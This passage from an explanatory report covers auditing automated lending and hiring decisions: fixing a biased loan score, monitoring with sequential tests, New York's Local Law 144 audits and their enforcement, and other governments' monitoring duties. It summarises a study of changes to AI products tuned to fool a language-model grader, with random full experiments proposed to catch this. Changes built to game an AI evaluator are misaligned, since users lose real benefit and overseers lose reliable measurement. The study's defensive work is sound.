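The lender doesn't yet know whether fraud losses fell by 25%, as it had hoped, whether the new input caused any drop, or how much of the fraud involved business loans. If nearly all of it involved small loans, the input serves little purpose in the business-loan model. Nobody has rerun the small-loan decisions without the input, so removing it there might help or hurt people in ways the lender hasn't seen.

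Until the missing facts are available, a compromise looks like the best option. The lender could take length of relationship out of the score and use it only to trigger an identity check, so that an honest new customer waits a few days instead of being refused. If the check catches about as much fraud, the lender will find it hard to justify keeping length of relationship in the score.

### Reopening past decisions

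A better model does not help applicants who were refused under the old one. The replay gives the lender a list of refused applicants whom the model would have recommended without the input. The list has more than 90 names because it also includes newer customers in group A. These customers were refused for the same reason and should get the same offer.

The lender can invite applicants the old model turned down to reapply, and assess them on current information. It shouldn't automatically send them the money, because a business that could afford a loan in February may have closed by December or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Long-standing customers who got a loan under the old model should keep it, since they did nothing wrong.

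### Checking the fix on new cases

The lender can't use last year's log to confirm that the fix works, because the reviewer chose the fix by looking at that log. Different people may apply next year, and officers may respond to the extra recommendations by overriding more of them. Before making the change, the lender should write down what would count as success, and then test the fix only on applications that arrive afterwards.

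The lender can score every new applicant with both the old and the new version, which shows immediately how many recommendations differ. Learning how officers respond takes longer. The cleanest method is to choose at random which version's recommendation the officer sees. The lender would need about 460 group B applicants under each version, nearly a year's worth in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the group's approval rate from 35% to 44%. Comparing new group B applicants with last year's 1,000 would require only about 300 new applicants, or under four months' worth, but the lender couldn't then tell the effect of the fix from a change in who applies.

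Defaults take even longer to show up. The lender should also check the small loans and other groups of applicants, in case the fix has only moved the harm to them.

Liu describes a court settlement under which an outsider must validate any new score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, before landlords can use it. This validation should catch a badly flawed score, but it can't show what landlords will do with the score, so it doesn't replace a check on new cases.

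### Monitoring without constant false alarms

Suppose the lender tests every month whether group B's approvals have fallen. At the usual 5% cut-off, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, if nothing has changed. Staff who have investigated a few false alarms tend to ignore later alarms. Dividing the cut-off by 12 brings the yearly risk back to about 5%, but the lender must then fix the number of tests in advance, and real changes take longer to detect.

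A sequential test lets the lender check after every decision. Suppose it expects to approve at least 45% of group B's business applicants after the fix, and wants to know if the rate falls back to 35%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes with each decision:

After an approval, multiply by 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78

After a refusal, multiply by 0.65 / 0.55 = 1.18

Each factor is the probability of that decision at a 35% approval rate, divided by its probability at 45%. If the true rate is 45%, the score stays at 1 on average (0.45 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 1.18 = 1). Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the lender can check it every day for years and raise the alarm at 20 without exceeding that risk of a false alarm. If the true rate has been 35% from the start, the score will typically reach 20 after about 145 applicants, or less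 than two months.

The test is slow to detect a drop in approvals after a good year, because the score will be close to zero and take a long time to rise. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, uses a version that allows for a change at any date. He also warns that the guarantee assumes the expected rate is known exactly. If the lender estimated the 45% from a few months of data, a small error could build up into a false alarm.

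### Sending some releases to a full experiment

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, wrote the paper for companies that use automated evaluation to decide which changes to their AI products to release. Such a company tests each change on stored cases, often using a language model to grade the results. It releases the changes that score well, drops those that score badly and tests the uncertain ones in an experiment with real users. It therefore stops learning how the changes it was most confident about affect users. A lender has a similar problem when it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

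His October 2026 proposal is to run the full experiment anyway on a random share of the changes that passed. In his simulation, very high scores stop predicting better results for users partway through, as could happen if developers learned to tailor changes to the grader. Without the random experiments, 31% of released changes brought users no benefit or harmed them, against a promised limit of 10%. A monitor that watched only the doubtful changes detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When 40% of the passing changes were tested by experiment, the monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds of releases after it began.

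The simulation uses a made-up case with a high share of experiments, so its 96% figure won't apply to other companies. The reasoning behind the proposal is more convincing than that figure. The lender makes only a handful of changes a year. If it makes five, testing 40% of them would cover only two, so it may as well test them all.

### When to repeat the whole review

Monitoring covers only the measures somebody chose, so the lender also has to repeat the wider search periodically. Liu points out that audit laws set the timing by the calendar or by changes to the system, but argues that it should depend on changes in the market, because changing house prices alone had narrowed the gap in Cook County's southern suburbs.

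The lender can combine these approaches by reviewing every year, after any new model or threshold, and whenever its applicants change noticeably, for example if group B's share of applications moves by five percentage points.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has tested whether a law can make employers do this kind of work. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 can comply.

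The city passed the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The study checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, or about 5%, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Galdón-Clavell describes this as 5% of "covered employers", but nobody outside those companies knows how many of them the law covered.

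Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers their tools. The law applies if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it above any other criterion or uses it to overrule people's conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer whose recruiters approve nearly every recommendation could still say that the recruiters decide, and so that the law doesn't apply.

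Employers also have a reason not to publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may see breaking the law as less risky than posting evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day for later ones, so that judgment could well be right for a large employer.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and judged them inadequate as evaluations of bias. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some of those tests used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others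 seemed to share the same underlying results.

The most widespread problem was missing data on applicants' sex or race, which affected 83% of the audits. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, while another 50 applicants are unidentified. If all 50 belong to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% (50 of 150) to 67% (100 of 150). If the top group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1.33. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that unidentified applicants resembled the others.

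Two of the six authors work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. The paper's data and code are public, so a sceptical employer can check the results.

### How the city enforced the law

The city was unlikely to catch employers that did not comply. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department she then led was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She also said it had received few complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, because the state comptroller's auditors later found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

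The comptroller's December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

New York City's enforcement agency has since become more aggressive. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a new analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they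 published in 2025, and it is unclear whether the agency has extended its new approach to hiring audits.

New York's experience is poor evidence against compulsory audits in general, because the city compelled very few employers to do them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the regulator, which would keep them in a public archive. That wouldn't affect employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them. If every large employer had to list its tools and explain why the law does or doesn't cover each one, those decisions would be visible, and it would be easier to punish an employer for a false statement than for saying nothing.

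### Duties to monitor and report

Other governments have made different choices about what must happen after a system goes into use.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Mainly the provider |
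| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | The national authority |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Assess impact before launch, then monitor for unintended outcomes | The department and, through published assessments, the public |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, from January 2027 | Organisations that use AI for important decisions about people | Give notice, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review | The person affected |

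Canada's directive comes closest to requiring an outcome review, but it covers only the federal government's own decisions. Article 72 applies to private companies, but Liu criticizes it for requiring continuous data collection without specifying what should trigger a review. It also places the duty on the provider, although the deployer usually holds the log and sees the results.

Article 73 works best for sudden events. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination in lending could qualify. But the 90 lost loans built up over a year, so a lender that never compared groups would not have found an incident to report.

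Colorado's 2024 law would have required an impact assessment at deployment, every year and within 90 days of a major change. Liu notes that the replacement, signed in May 2026, drops the assessments. An explanation can help a refused applicant correct a mistake such as the payroll error, but it won't reveal a gap between groups.

### Who should do the review

| Reviewer | Likely access | Conflict of interest |
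|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The log, documents and staff, but often not the provider's model | Judges colleagues' work, and managers can bury the report |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the client for repeat business |
| Regulator | Records it has the legal power to demand | Political pressure, and reluctance to expose its own past failures |
| Independent researchers | Public data, made-up applications or data a company agrees to share | Want striking results, and may need the company's goodwill to get more data |

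An internal team can start right away and knows where the records are. But outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish them, according to *Can AI be Auditable?*. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and found no audit in which it gave a failing result.

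A reviewer's access to information about the system can matter as much as their independence. Barcelona's employment agency used a recruitment platform from TalentClue, which gave neither the agency nor Galdón-Clavell the details of how the platform matched and ranked candidates. The best time for a deployer to ask for such access is before signing the contract, when it can still choose another provider.

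The lender could have an internal team run the monthly checks and an outside auditor repeat the full review each year. It should agree on the fee and the auditor's right to publish before anyone sees the results. It could also change auditors every few years, so that no firm depends on keeping this client happy.

Even a frank and independent auditor may achieve little without the power to make anyone respond. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The 89-page final report, published in 2020, criticised the company severely but contained no binding commitments. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. By contrast, Liu notes that a 2022 court settlement required the company, by then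 called Meta, to report to an independent reviewer every four months against numerical targets. The lender's board can apply a milder form of that pressure by answering every finding in writing, with a name and a date beside each promised change.
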